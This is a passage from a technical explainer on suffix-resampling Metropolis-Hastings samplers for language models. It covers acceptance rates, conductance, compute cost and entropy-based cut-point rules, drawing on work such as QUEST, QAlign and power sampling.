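The last column of the table has a maximum because a longer suffix changes more tokens but succeeds less often. L is proportional to D, so the best length is the one that maximises D · 2Φ(−√D). The maximum is at D ≈ 1.42, where the acceptance rate is 0.234 and

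L ≈ 2.83 · (β/σ)²

which is 71 tokens for the table. The peak is broad, and suffixes of 50 or 100 tokens lose only about 5%.

The acceptance rate of 0.234 is well known from random-walk Metropolis, which proposes a new point by adding a small random amount to every coordinate of the current one. Roberts, Gelman and Gilks proved the first such result in 1997. According to *Weak convergence of Metropolis algorithms for non-i.i.d. target distributions* (2007), the result holds for Gaussian proposals as the number of dimensions grows, under regularity conditions on the target. *Optimal Scaling of Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithms on General Target Distributions* (Yang, Roberts and Rosenthal, 2019) obtains the same rate under weaker conditions by maximising the expected squared jumping distance, the average squared distance that the chain moves in a step.

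Choosing the suffix length in the additive model leads to the same equation as choosing the step size in a random walk. The variance of the log acceptance ratio grows in proportion to the number of new tokens in the additive model, and to the squared distance in the random walk.

But the resemblance doesn't make an acceptance rate of 0.234 a good setting for suffix resampling. A random-walk move changes every coordinate, whereas a chain that always resampled the last 71 tokens of a 100-token text could never change the first 29. An average of 0.234 is also a poor target for a sampler with uniform cuts, because the average mixes very different acceptance rates. For 100-token texts and the settings in the table, uniform cuts give an average acceptance of 0.37 and 13.6 accepted tokens per step, or 82% of the peak.

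### Counting generated tokens favours the shortest suffixes

Accepted tokens per step would be a sensible measure if every step took the same amount of compute. If we measure compute by the number of tokens the model generates, we should divide by the suffix length L, which leaves the acceptance rate. That rate is always highest for the shortest suffix, so a sampler tuned to maximize it would regenerate only the last token. Almost every proposal would be accepted, but the earlier tokens would never change.

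In practice, the compute per step is somewhere in between, because part of it is fixed, such as scoring the finished text, and part grows with L. If the fixed part takes as much compute as generating 10 tokens, the best suffix length for the table's settings is about 18. If it takes as much as generating 50 tokens, the best length is about 35. A reward model that takes a lot of compute is therefore a reason to cut earlier.

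Even this combined measure counts every token equally, although the first token can change only when the chain accepts a complete rewrite. A sampler therefore needs some early cuts, even if they score poorly on either measure. The acceptance rate helps estimate how much computation those cuts will take, but it can't be used to decide how often to make them.

### Predicting acceptance for other targets

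The same calculation works for any target whose acceptance rule compares the values of s(y) for two texts, where s(y) combines the log weight of text y with corrections for how the sampler proposed it. If s is roughly normal with variance v among fresh suffixes for a given prefix, then D = v/2 and the average acceptance for that prefix is 2Φ(−√(v/2)).

A programmer can estimate v before running a chain by generating perhaps 20 suffixes from the same cut and computing s for each. A variance of 2 predicts an acceptance of 0.32, and a variance of 8 predicts 0.05. (The additive model and this extension are worked out here and have not been tested on a language model.)

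For the pure score target, s contains −log g(y), where g is the model that generates the suffixes. If the log probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, this term alone contributes 5 to the variance of s for a 20-token suffix. Even if β were so large that the reward hardly mattered, the chain would accept about 11% of such suffixes. Under the reward-tilted target, acceptance would approach 1 as β grew.

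For the power distribution with proposals at temperature 1/α, s is −(α − 1) times the Rényi entropy summed over tokens. Acceptance depends on how much that sum varies between suffixes written after the same prefix. If it varies as though each token contributed an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, then the quantity that replaces σ/β is 0.3 at α = 4. The number of accepted tokens per step then peaks at a suffix of about 31 tokens, which is short compared with a typical solution to a mathematics problem.

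### Tuning β to reach a chosen acceptance rate

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, applies QUEST's suffix proposals to the reward-tilted target in order to answer questions. They note that the acceptance rate depends on σ_r/β, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward among whole responses to a prompt. They chose β for an average acceptance rate of about 50% on 128 training samples from the school mathematics dataset GSM8K. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on mathematics and β = 0.5 for a general one.

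In the additive model with uniform cuts, an average acceptance of 50% corresponds to σ_r/β of about 1.5. At that ratio, the chain would accept about 30% of complete rewrites, and the average reward under the target would be 1.5 standard deviations above the base model's, about the same as the expected reward of the best of nine independent draws from the base model. If real rewards behave similarly, the 50% rule gives a fairly mild target.

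β is part of the target, so raising it to improve acceptance produces a chain that moves more easily but samples from a different distribution. Faria and Smith kept β = 0.5 for all five benchmarks in their general experiment. Since the spread of rewards differs between prompts, the same β can produce frequent acceptance on one prompt and long runs of rejections on another.

They say the relatively high acceptance rate ensures that the chain mixes well and does not get stuck in a single mode. An average rate is not enough to establish this, because late cuts, which are easily accepted, can raise the average even when proposals from early cuts are almost always rejected.

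### Rewards that hinge on one token

The additive model spreads reward evenly over a text, but in a mathematics solution a single wrong step can determine the whole reward. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and its reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 30th token determines whether the answer is right. The base model gets that token right 10% of the time, and β is 0.2.

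Once the chain has reached its target distribution, it is at a right answer 94% of the time. A cut that regenerates the 30th token, which decides the answer, has an average acceptance of 0.16, whether the suffix has 71 tokens or 100. Any later cut has an acceptance of 1, because the reward can no longer change. In this example, the suffix's length therefore affects acceptance only by determining whether the suffix includes the 30th token. Uniform cuts give a high average acceptance of 0.75, but the chain switches between right and wrong answers only about once in 290 steps.

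Faria and Smith found evidence that real rewards have this kind of structure. With all three reward models they used, the rewards of independent responses to a single prompt formed two humps, and a mixture of two normal distributions fitted them well. They suspect this comes from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which encourages the reward model to separate responses into two groups. If an early step determines the group, resampling from a late cut can change the reward only within the same hump.

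When a formula sets the score, one token can also change it a lot. Dorman and colleagues used the automated readability index, which adds 4.71 times the average number of characters per word to half the average number of words per sentence, then subtracts 21.43. A 40-word text with four characters per word scores 17.4 if it is one sentence. A full stop in the middle lowers the score to 7.4.

They capped the index at 15, partly because rare texts with both a very high index and a high probability had caused very low acceptance rates. With strong bias, their chains often got stuck on a single text with an extreme value. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if the most extreme scores are of order 10^m, the bias should go up to about 10^(−m), which means a β no smaller than about 10^m. They say the right range depends on the model, prompt and score, so some experimentation will probably be necessary.

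The score distributions they estimated were also strongly non-Gaussian. They describe this as common when there are correlations, which here come from generating tokens in sequence. If the contributions of neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, the variance of a suffix's reward grows faster than L, and long suffixes do worse than the table suggests.

The 0.234 rule can also fail in its original setting when the target is much narrower in some directions than in others, as Sherlock and Roberts (2009) show in *Optimal scaling of the random walk Metropolis on elliptically symmetric unimodal targets*. In a text, a token that controls most of the reward is comparable to one of these narrow directions.

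### Accepted proposals that change nothing

The table counts every regenerated token as a change, but a model often generates the same token again. Suppose that at each position near the end of a sentence, the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. Two independent draws agree at one position with probability 0.905, so a new five-token suffix matches the old one 61% of the time, and a 20-token suffix 14% of the time.

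If the new suffix is an exact copy of the old one, the acceptance ratio is 1, so the chain always accepts it and the program records a success although the text has not changed. Partial copies also distort the count. If the new suffix begins with the same three tokens as the old one, the move has the same effect as cutting three tokens later. The first position where the two texts differ is a better measure of progress than the cut point.

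Predictable stretches also occur before the end of a text. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, measured the entropy of each next-token distribution in reasoning traces. High-entropy positions were few and clustered, with long, nearly deterministic stretches between them. When they divided answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, into blocks, 56.7% of the blocks had low entropy throughout. They argue that resampling within such a block would change essentially no tokens. A suffix that continues past the block can still change later tokens, but cutting at the next uncertain position would have nearly the same effect.

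### What QUEST measured

Faria and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1 when using QUEST to sample ALMA-7B's translations from English into Russian. The chain accepted fewer proposals when β was small, as the additive model predicts.

They also counted the distinct translations among those accepted and found many repeats. They attribute the repeats partly to predictable endings and partly to there being few probable translations with a high reward, on which the chain can get stuck. They suggest raising the model's temperature or choosing the last few cut points less often, but tested neither.

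As β fell, QUEST's accepted cuts concentrated towards the end of the sentence. QUEST draws its cuts uniformly, so the distribution of accepted cuts shows how the acceptance rate varies with position. This comes closest to measuring the trade-off in the table, as neither Faria and Smith nor Dorman and colleagues report acceptance by cut position.

The additive model gives the same pattern. For 100-token texts with σ/β = 0.2, cuts in the last quarter make up 43% of all accepted cuts, and 75% when β is half as large. Dorman and colleagues similarly explain that early cuts fail because they discard nearly everything that gave the old text its extreme score, so the new text's score is likely to be ordinary.

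However, reward only partly explains why QUEST's accepted cuts concentrate near the end. Its main experiments used the pure score target, whose suffix ratio would favour late cuts even if all translations had the same reward. Exact copies are also most common near the end, and the chain always accepts them, so the concentration of accepted cuts overstates how many useful changes the chain makes there.

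If the variation per token stays the same, longer texts should be harder for the sampler because a complete rewrite has a larger D. Faria and colleagues did find that QUEST's translation quality fell as source texts became longer. They mention that uniform cuts might need more steps on long texts, but think a weakness of the quality metric is the more important cause, because it had not been trained on long texts. The score that QUEST was optimising improved regardless of length, so the chains had probably not stopped moving, although they could still have been far from their target distribution.

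### What a step costs

If a text has n tokens and the cut point is uniform, the suffix is equally likely to have any length from 1 to n. A step therefore generates (n + 1)/2 tokens on average if new texts are about as long as old ones. For a 30-token translation, a first draft and 127 steps require generating about 2,000 tokens, whereas 128 independent translations require 3,840.

QUEST generates about half as many tokens as ancestral sampling for the same number of samples. By Faria and colleagues' formulas, T samples of length N take (T + 1)N/2 tokens with QUEST and TN with ancestral sampling. Their text mistakenly says that QUEST produces about twice as many, but Faria and Smith give the correct comparison in their later paper. The ratio was the same in Dorman and colleagues' experiments, where about 400 million tokens were enough for roughly 8 million chain steps or 4 million independent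 completions of 100 tokens.

QUEST was slower than ancestral sampling, even though it generated only half as many tokens. It took six hours instead of one, or 84 milliseconds per sample compared with 14. That is about twelve times as long per generated token.

One reason is that the steps for one source text must happen in sequence, although the processor need not sit idle, because a program can advance the chains for many source texts together. The other is that QUEST scores every candidate with a large quality-estimation model. Faria and colleagues name both causes but don't say how much time each one took. They suggest distilling the quality-estimation model into a smaller one, which would help most if scoring takes most of the time.

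A sampler can also avoid some of the work on the prefix. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Faria and Smith point out that both the base model and the reward model can reuse these results for the prompt and the prefix. This works if the reward model reads from left to right, like the base model, but QUEST's metric uses a network in which every token can influence the representation of every other token. Changing even the last word of a translation therefore requires scoring the whole sentence again, so late cuts don't reduce the scoring work, even though they save the most generation.

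## How the chain moves among possible texts

All the texts a model can write after a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each node below it is the opening of a text, and the branches leaving a node are the tokens that can come next. Each finished text is a leaf. A proposal with cut point c goes back from the current leaf to the node at depth c and follows a new random path down from there. It keeps the first c tokens, so it can only reach leaves below that node.

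If two texts share their first k tokens and then differ, only the k + 1 cuts from 0 to k can take the chain from one to the other in one step. "The train to Vienna leaves later today." has nine tokens, counting the full stop and the end token. Five of the nine cuts can replace "leaves" with "departs". Only c = 0 can lead to "Today the train to Vienna leaves later.", and the model must then generate "Today" first. If it does this one time in ten, the chain proposes a sentence with that opening about once in 90 steps.

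The chain tries many endings for each opening. This helps when a good opening is hard to find and worth keeping, but it is a drawback when the target distribution spreads its probability over several openings.

### Conductance

Conductance measures how readily a chain leaves a set of texts. For a set A that holds at most half of the target's probability, the conductance Φ(A) is the probability that the chain's next step leaves A, given a current text drawn from the target distribution restricted to A. Zhou and colleagues use this definition to compare ways of choosing cut points.

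A single set A with low conductance Φ(A) is enough to make mixing slow. If the chain starts from a draw from the target restricted to A, each step adds at most Φ(A) to the probability of being outside A, so after t steps that probability is at most t · Φ(A). Under the target, it is at least 1/2. The chain therefore needs at least 1/(4Φ(A)) steps to get within 1/4 of the target probability. With a conductance of 0.001, that is 250 steps.

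### How rarely the first token changes

Suppose every text has length n and the cut point is chosen uniformly. Each step of suffix resampling then picks one of n simpler chains at random, one for each cut point, and takes a step of that chain. *PreSTO* (2026), which describes a faster implementation of power sampling, points out that each of these chains satisfies detailed balance on its own, as does their uniform mixture. The chain with cut point c = 0 is whole-response resampling.

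Let A be the set of texts that begin with "The". The chains with c of 1 or more keep the first token, so they never leave A. The chain with c = 0 leaves with conductance Φ_whole(A), and the program picks it with probability 1/n. Therefore

Φ_suffix(A) = Φ_whole(A) / n

The equality is exact because a complete rewrite has the same acceptance probability in both samplers when the lengths are equal. It holds for any target and any proposal model.

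Suffix resampling thus leaves the texts with a given first token n times less often per step. Its steps generate (n + 1)/2 tokens on average instead of n, which makes up for only part of this. For each departure it generates (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as whole-response resampling. With 40-token texts, leaving takes 40 times as many steps and 20.5 times as many tokens. (This proof is worked out here. If lengths vary, the factor for steps lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest texts.)

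A chain of 128 steps on 40-token texts proposes a complete rewrite 3.2 times on average. With probability (39/40)¹²⁸, or about 4%, it never proposes one, so the first token cannot change. Many more chains propose complete rewrites but reject them all. In the additive model with σ/β = 0.2, a chain accepts 37% of complete rewrites at this length, and the probability that it accepts none in 128 steps is roughly 30%. For 200-token texts, 53% of chains never propose a new first token.

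One step in n resamples the whole response, so the conductance of any set of texts is at least 1/n of what it would be if every step did so. The chain can also leave most sets by resampling a shorter suffix.

The first token changes slowly, and how much this matters depends on the target. If 95% of the target's probability is on texts that begin with "The", a chain that starts with "The" and never changes it misses only the other 5%. The first token may also have little influence on the rest of the text, since a solution can use the same method whether it begins with "We" or "To".

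Choices of method are more serious and often come early. If the first b tokens settle the method of a proof, only b of the n possible cuts can change it, so the set of texts using one method has a conductance of at most b/n. Zhou and colleagues prove this bound for a stylised tree with a few real choices separated by stretches of forced tokens, and conclude that the mixing time under uniform cuts is at least proportional to n/b. Their example is a proof about how well a learning algorithm generalises, which can use either of two standard arguments. If a 3,072-token answer settles on one of them within 50 tokens, each step has a 1.6% chance of reopening the choice. They also prove that cutting where the model is uncertain removes the dependence on n in the stylised tree. Guo and colleagues similarly say that uniform cuts explore too little where different kinds of solution diverge.

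Real answers are less rigid than the stylised tree. Zhou and colleagues cut solutions to MATH500 problems at several positions and generated 16 new suffixes from each. Even at the positions where the model's uncertainty had risen least, the 16 suffixes gave seven or eight different final answers on average. So a cut in an unpromising place can still change the final answer, although a chain would have rejected some of these proposals.

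### Two blocks: quick to find, slow to leave

The first-token result compares only how often two samplers leave a set of texts. Suffix resampling can be much faster at initially finding a good text.

Suppose a text consists of two blocks of equal length, and the base model writes a good version of each with probability 0.01. A good first block earns one point, and a good second block earns another only if the first is good, much as a correct calculation is useful only after a correct set-up. The program cuts at the start or in the middle, with probability 1/2 each, and β is so small that the chain rejects every proposal that would lose a point.

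From a text with no points, a step cuts at the start and produces a good first block with probability 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.005, so this takes about 200 steps. The first block stays good from then on. A step cuts in the middle and produces a good second block with the same probability, which takes about another 200 steps. The text therefore has both points after about 400 steps. When whole responses are generated instead, both blocks are good with probability 0.0001, so it takes 10,000 attempts on average.

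Once the chain has both points, switching to a different good first block is much harder. A cut at the start also discards the second block, and the chain accepts the result only if both new blocks are good. The probability per step is 1/2 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, so a switch takes about 20,000 steps. During that time the chain replaces its second block with another good one about 100 times, so its output keeps changing even though the first block stays the same.

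The comparison is the same in tokens as in steps. Each step generates three quarters of a text on average, so finding the first good text uses as many tokens as generating 300 whole responses, and each later switch uses as many as generating 15,000. Whole-response resampling takes 10,000 responses in both cases. Starting again from a fresh draft produces a good text in only 400 steps, which is one argument for running parallel chains.

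A slightly weaker preference for reward makes switching easier. At β = 0.145, the chain accepts the loss of one point with probability 1/1,000. About 90% of the target's probability is still on texts with both points, and finding the first one still takes about 415 steps. But about once in 2,000 steps, the chain accepts a bad second block. Until it finds a good one again, a cut at the start needs to produce only a good first block, and such a switch is about as likely as the recovery of the second block. The average time to reach another fully good text with a different first block falls from 20,000 steps to about 3,500. (The example and its figures are worked out here for the reward-tilted target.)

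Whole-response resampling can't build on a partial success because its proposals ignore the current text. For text that must obey a formal grammar, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses suffix proposals as local moves that preserve part of the current structure. It notes that a proposal independent of the current text reduces the method to resampled importance sampling, which draws texts independently and then reweights them.

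### QUEST's quality and diversity

Faria and colleagues' 2024 results are consistent with a chain that finds texts quickly and leaves them slowly. They used ALMA-7B and Tower-7B to translate test sets from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23) between English and German and between English and Russian. With both directions included, this gave eight combinations of model and translation direction. For each source text, they compared 128 steps of QUEST with 128 ancestral samples at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0.

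QUEST optimised a metric that uses only the source and the translation. Faria and colleagues judged quality with a different metric, which also uses a human reference translation, so that QUEST would benefit less from exploiting flaws in the metric it optimised. The two metrics belong to the same family and may share some flaws. Faria and colleagues measured diversity by how little the translations of a source overlapped in wording.

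By these measures, QUEST did better than ancestral sampling in six of the eight combinations. It improved quality by up to two points between English and Russian. Ancestral sampling gave better quality from German into English, even though QUEST scored much higher on the metric it optimised. QUEST also did better on all four further language pairs that Faria and colleagues tried with ALMA-7B, including English and Icelandic, a pair with much less training data.

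The diversity score is a less useful measure of how the chain moves. As printed, its formula skips pairs of identical translations, so the score doesn't drop when a chain stays on one translation for 50 steps. Faria and colleagues found many repeats among the accepted translations. The score also counts differences anywhere in the sentence, so a hundred translations with the same opening can score as diverse if their endings differ.

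The overlap test compared QUEST's output with a pool of 512 independent ancestral samples, four times as many as QUEST produced, using ALMA-7B to translate from English into Russian. For a given source text, QUEST's output more often had no translations in common with the pool than a second set of ancestral samples did, although QUEST's translations were better on average.

We would expect this from the two-block example. A text with a probability of 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of appearing among 512 independent draws, while the chain finds one in about 400 steps. However, a chain stuck on texts with the same unusual opening would also share nothing with the pool. The pure score target also makes unusual texts more likely. The overlap test is therefore good evidence that the chain reaches unlikely texts with high scores, but weak evidence that it explores many kinds of them.

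The average reward rose with the number of steps, while it stayed level for ancestral sampling. The standard deviation of the reward fell. Faria and colleagues take this as a sign that the chain was approaching its target. The rise shows that the early samples did not come from the target, but a running average over all samples would keep rising for a while after the chain had levelled off. A level curve would not prove that the chain had mixed, either. In the two-block example, the reward is flat from about step 400, but the chain needs thousands more steps to try a second good opening.

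The same problem affects the results on long sources, where QUEST did worse than ancestral sampling at translating between English and German. Faria and colleagues blame the metric more than the sampler, partly because the score that QUEST optimised improved at every length. But a chain that kept one opening and improved only the text after it would also raise the score, so the improvement doesn't rule out slow exploration.

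Faria and colleagues say that regenerating only the suffix becomes restrictive once the chain reaches a high-quality region, because it then accepts only minor changes and mixes more slowly. They also note that the accepted translations of a source begin in only a few different ways, and suggest running parallel chains to address this. Faria and Smith likewise say that the shared prefix limits how fast the chain can explore.

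### Later measurements compare separate runs

QUEST's diversity figures are for the output of single chains. Later work on power sampling has mostly measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k separate runs gives a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues report that their sampler's pass@k on MATH500 is comparable to that of standard sampling, even though a single run of their sampler is more often correct. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same target by extending and reweighting many partial texts at once, and its pass@k matches that of Metropolis-Hastings power sampling at every k.

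These results are reassuring about the output of several runs, but they can't show whether a single chain explores well, because each run starts afresh. If every chain stayed at its first draft, k runs would produce k independent drafts, and pass@k would indicate as much diversity as sampling directly from the model.

Pass@k also misses differences among the correct answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, point out that for a given problem it depends only on C, the probability that a single run is correct:

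pass@k = 1 − (1 − C)^k

It makes no difference whether the correct runs follow many lines of reasoning or one. Yang and colleagues tested majority voting over eight answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, replacing ordinary samples with samples from the power distribution at α = 4 made the vote less accurate, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

They trace part of the loss to the way the power distribution treats separate paths to the same answer. Suppose that three solutions with probability 0.2 each reach the correct answer and a single solution with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong one. The correct answer wins the vote under the base model, by 60% to 30%. At α = 4, the three correct solutions have a total weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins with 63%. (These numbers are invented.)

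The samples in this test came from an approximate sampler that uses no Metropolis-Hastings chain, but a chain that mixed perfectly would have the same problem because the argument is about the target distribution. When a sampler's output has little variety, the cause may be a narrow target, a slow chain or both. Longer runs or better cuts can help only with a slow chain.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports less favourable results for the Metropolis-Hastings power sampler, using Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The chain and standard sampling each ran with eight random seeds, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, ran once. On 30 problems from 2025, the chain solved 13.75%, standard sampling at temperature 0.6 solved 9.58%, and greedy decoding solved 13.33%. On 90 problems from earlier years,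 the chain and standard sampling both solved 10.00%, and greedy decoding solved 11.11%.

With the chain, the share of responses that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The power distribution may explain this. In a loop, the model is almost certain of each next token, so the acceptance rule strongly favours the loop. If a replacement of equal length adds 300 tokens with an average Rényi entropy of 0.05 nats and the loop has almost no entropy, the chain accepts the replacement with a probability of about e⁻⁴⁵ at α = 4. Resampling from a cut inside the loop usually continues it, so to escape, the chain has to cut before the loop began and then accept a much less predictable suffix. Low-temperature proposals could also produce more loops by themselves, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

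A variant that resampled only at positions selected by a trained classifier did worse than ordinary sampling when given several attempts. With 16 samples for each of the 120 problems, it solved 29 problems (24.17%) at least once, compared with 36 (30.00%) for the base model. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it goes against the finding that power sampling preserves diversity across runs.

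Evidence about movement within a chain is more indirect. Faria and Smith ran chains of 1,024 samples on five benchmarks and took the most common answer in each chain, or the most representative text where answers were open-ended. They compared this with a vote over 1,024 independent responses, each weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). With enough samples, both methods give the answer that the reward-tilted distribution favours. The chain did better on all five benchmarks, for example by 58.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, and its error rate kept falling as they drew more samples. On school mathematics problems, it continued to improve up to 4,096 samples.

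The chain's advantage over independent responses suggests that it reached good answers the base model seldom produces. The continuing improvement suggests that at least some chains were still moving towards better answers after hundreds of steps. But a vote shows only where a chain spent most of its time, so in the two-block example, a chain that found one good opening and never left it would do as well in the vote as one that visited every good opening.

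## Choosing where to cut

The cut distribution does not affect which distribution a correct sampler converges to, as long as the sampler sometimes proposes a complete rewrite and includes the ratio of cut probabilities in its acceptance rule. The choice of cut points then only changes how many steps and tokens the chain needs.

Uniform cuts are the usual choice. Dorman and colleagues adopt them from transition path sampling, and QUEST and Karan and Du's sampler use them too. They require only the length of the text, the correction is simply the ratio n/n′, and there is no heuristic that could miss an important position. But they rarely resample the early tokens of a long text.

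### Fewer cuts near the end

Faria and colleagues suggested choosing the last few cut points less often because cuts there tend to reproduce the current translation. How much time this would save depends on whether scoring or generation takes most of the time. In a 30-token text, the last five cut points account for a sixth of all steps under uniform cuts, but only 3% of the generated tokens. A program that scores every candidate with a large metric, as QUEST does, could avoid a sixth of its scoring. A power sampler has no separate scorer, so it would save very little.

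Weights that depend on the distance from the end also complicate the acceptance rule. Suppose the program chooses each cut in proportion to the number of tokens it would regenerate, n − c. A cut after 10 tokens then has probability 2/78 in a 12-token text and 5/120 in a 15-token text, so a move from the shorter text to the longer one has a correction factor of 1.6. The shortcut W(y)/W(y′) does not hold for such weights and would give 0.65.

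Weights that depend only on c avoid this problem and have a similar effect. For example, the program could give each cut point 2% less weight than the one before it. In a 200-token text, the last quarter then gets 3% of the cuts instead of 25%, and the chance of a complete rewrite rises from 0.5% to 2%. The average suffix grows from about 100 tokens to 155, so each step generates about half as many tokens again. (These figures are worked out here, and nobody appears to have tested such a rule on a language model.)

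### Cutting at lines and sentences

Solutions to mathematics problems are usually written in separate lines, and a program could cut only at the start of a line. If a 1,000-token solution has 20 lines, each Metropolis-Hastings step then has a 1 in 20 chance of proposing a complete rewrite. Every token can still change, because the program can regenerate the line that contains it. If the choice of method comes in the middle of a line, cutting at the start of that line requires generating only a few extra tokens.

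Cutting at line breaks is easy because the last kept token shows whether a new line begins. Cutting at sentence ends needs more care. A program that cuts after every full stop will sometimes cut inside "3.14", which does no harm. But if it checks the next token to avoid such cuts, it has to reject some candidates, for the same reason as a program that cuts at word boundaries.

Zhou and colleagues mention cutting at the start of each proof step but do not pursue the idea, because such rules do not carry over between kinds of task. This matters less for a sampler built for a single task. Cutting at line breaks also does not require the model's probabilities, unlike the uncertainty-based rules they prefer.

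### A fixed share of complete rewrites

The program can also propose a complete rewrite in a share of steps fixed in advance, say 5%, and use another cut rule for the rest. Each kind of move satisfies detailed balance by itself, so each keeps its own acceptance rule. For complete rewrites, the chance of choosing the cut is the same for every text, so the length ratio disappears. With the reward-tilted target and base-model proposals, the program accepts a complete rewrite with probability min{1, exp((r′ − r)/β)}. If it applied the factor n/n′ to these moves as well, it would favour short texts.

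With 200 tokens and uniform cuts, one step in 200 proposes a complete rewrite. Reserving 5% of steps for complete rewrites makes them ten times as frequent. This increases the number of generated tokens by only about 5%, because a complete rewrite is about twice as long as the average suffix. The conductance of any set of texts is then at least 5% of what it would be if every step resampled the whole response, regardless of text length. If the chain rejects nearly all complete rewrites, the program wastes about a tenth of its tokens on them.

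*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports the closest experiment, which compares uniform cuts with complete rewrites at every step. The target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's distribution restricted to texts that obey a grammar. Each chain starts with a draft from grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the grammar but distorts the model's distribution. The experiment covered 36 small problems, such as writing a formula that meets a specification, with 100 runs of each sampler. After ten steps, uniform cuts had reduced the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target by a factor of 2.1 relative to the drafts, and complete rewrites had reduced it by a factor of 5.1.

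The comparison holds the number of steps equal, but ten complete rewrites use about as many tokens as 20 steps with uniform cuts, so part of the advantage might disappear if the number of tokens were equal instead. We should still expect this result from short chains. With 30-token texts, a uniform-cut chain has a 71% chance of never proposing a complete rewrite in ten steps. Most chains therefore still begin as their drafts did, and any distortion in the choice of openings remains.

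### Weighting cuts by the model's uncertainty

Since a cut inside a predictable stretch gains almost nothing over a cut at the next uncertain position, several samplers choose cuts by the entropy of the next-token distribution. After c kept tokens, it is

h_c = −Σ p(v | first c tokens) · log p(v | first c tokens)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Like the Rényi entropy, it equals log k for k equally likely tokens.

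The Priority rule in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* weights each cut by the perplexity of the next token, exp(h_c). This mildly favors uncertain positions. A forced position has weight 1, and an even choice between two tokens has weight 2. If a text has 90 forced positions and 10 even choices, the even choices get 18% of the cuts instead of 10%. No position has a weight below 1, so a complete rewrite is always possible.

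On the 36 grammar problems, Priority reduced the divergence by a factor of 2.4, only slightly more than uniform cuts. It did better in a test of fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Each sampler generated 100 starting inputs for a fuzzer, which ran in five one-hour trials. With Priority, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the code branches in the database engine SQLite, compared with 32.9% for uniform cuts, 32.4% for complete rewrites and 28.3% for grammar-constrained decoding. The order was the same for an XML parser. The confidence intervals for Priority and uniform cuts overlap on SQLite but not on the parser.

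Of the three cut rules, complete rewrites came closest to the target but gave the lowest coverage. The paper suggests that Priority may be better at exploring variants of a single output, which is useful for fuzzing. Someone who needs accurate frequencies would have reason to prefer complete rewrites.

### The entropy-cut rule

Zhou and colleagues use a much stronger preference for uncertain positions. They want to cut at the few decisions that shape a solution, but entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so weighting by entropy would spread the cuts over the whole stretch. They use the rise in entropy from one position to the next instead:

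Δ_c = max{0, h_c − h_(c−1)}

and choose the cut point with probability

λ(c; y) = Δ_c^κ / (sum of Δ^κ over all cut points of y)

An exponent κ of 0 gives uniform cuts, and their experiments use κ = 4. If the entropy never rises, the program chooses uniformly.

For example, suppose the entropies after 0 to 9 tokens are 1.5, 0.1, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05, 0.65, 0.1 and 0. The entropy rises by 1.2 at c = 2 and by 0.6 at c = 7. The fourth powers of these rises are 2.07 and 0.13, so the program cuts after two tokens 94% of the time and after seven tokens 6% of the time. It never cuts after three or four tokens, although the entropy is still quite high there.

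It also never cuts at c = 0, the most uncertain position in this text, because there is no earlier entropy to compare with. The first two tokens can therefore never change. In general, the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues print keeps every token before the first rise in entropy, so the chain cannot reach all texts and does not converge to the target. Their appendix gives the remedy. It allows c = 0 and adds a small constant ε, a uniform floor, to every weight:

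λ(c; y) ∝ Δ_c^κ + ε

With the floor, every cut has a positive probability, so the convergence proof holds. They say that ε can be arbitrarily small, but although the sampler still converges with a tiny ε, it may do so slowly. If the fourth powers add up to 2.2 and ε is 0.00001, the program proposes a complete rewrite about once in 220,000 steps. Making a fixed share of the proposals complete rewrites solves the same problem, and the programmer can choose the share.

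A high exponent also makes the correction W(y)/W(y′) more important. Suppose the current text has only the jump of 0.6, the program cuts there, and the new suffix contains a jump of 1.2. The total weight rises from 0.13 to 2.20, so the correction multiplies the acceptance ratio by 0.06. Without it, the chain would visit the new text 17 times too often relative to the current one. With κ = 1, the correction would be 0.33.

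The entropies need not be exact, as long as the program computes them the same way for both texts. If the interface reports only the 20 most likely tokens, an estimate from those is enough.

### Do jumps in entropy mark decisions?

Zhou and colleagues tested this with the resampled MATH500 solutions. They cut each solution at ten places, five in the top tenth of entropy jumps and five in the bottom tenth, and measured how much the 16 new suffixes from each cut differed from one another.

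| Cut at | Edit distance between suffixes | Share of distinct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-decile jumps | 0.287 | 0.63 |
| Bottom-decile jumps | 0.216 | 0.47 |

The edit distance is the average number of token changes needed to turn one suffix into another, divided by the average suffix length. Sixteen suffixes gave about ten different answers after a large jump and seven or eight after a small one. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, given that κ = 4 weights a jump 16 times as heavily as one half its size.

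The comparison does not control for position in the text, so if large jumps tend to come earlier, some of the difference may reflect how much of the solution remained to be written. It also counts every fall in entropy as a jump of zero, so the bottom tenth probably consists entirely of zeros. That group can include positions just after a decision, where entropy is falling but still high, so the test does not show whether jumps are a better guide than entropy itself.

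Suffixes may also differ only in wording. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the cuts themselves. They showed it the solution around each cut, but not which sampler had chosen the cut or what happened next. It labelled a cut as a decision point if the solution could continue from there with a different approach or another substantive choice, such as a different equation or subgoal.

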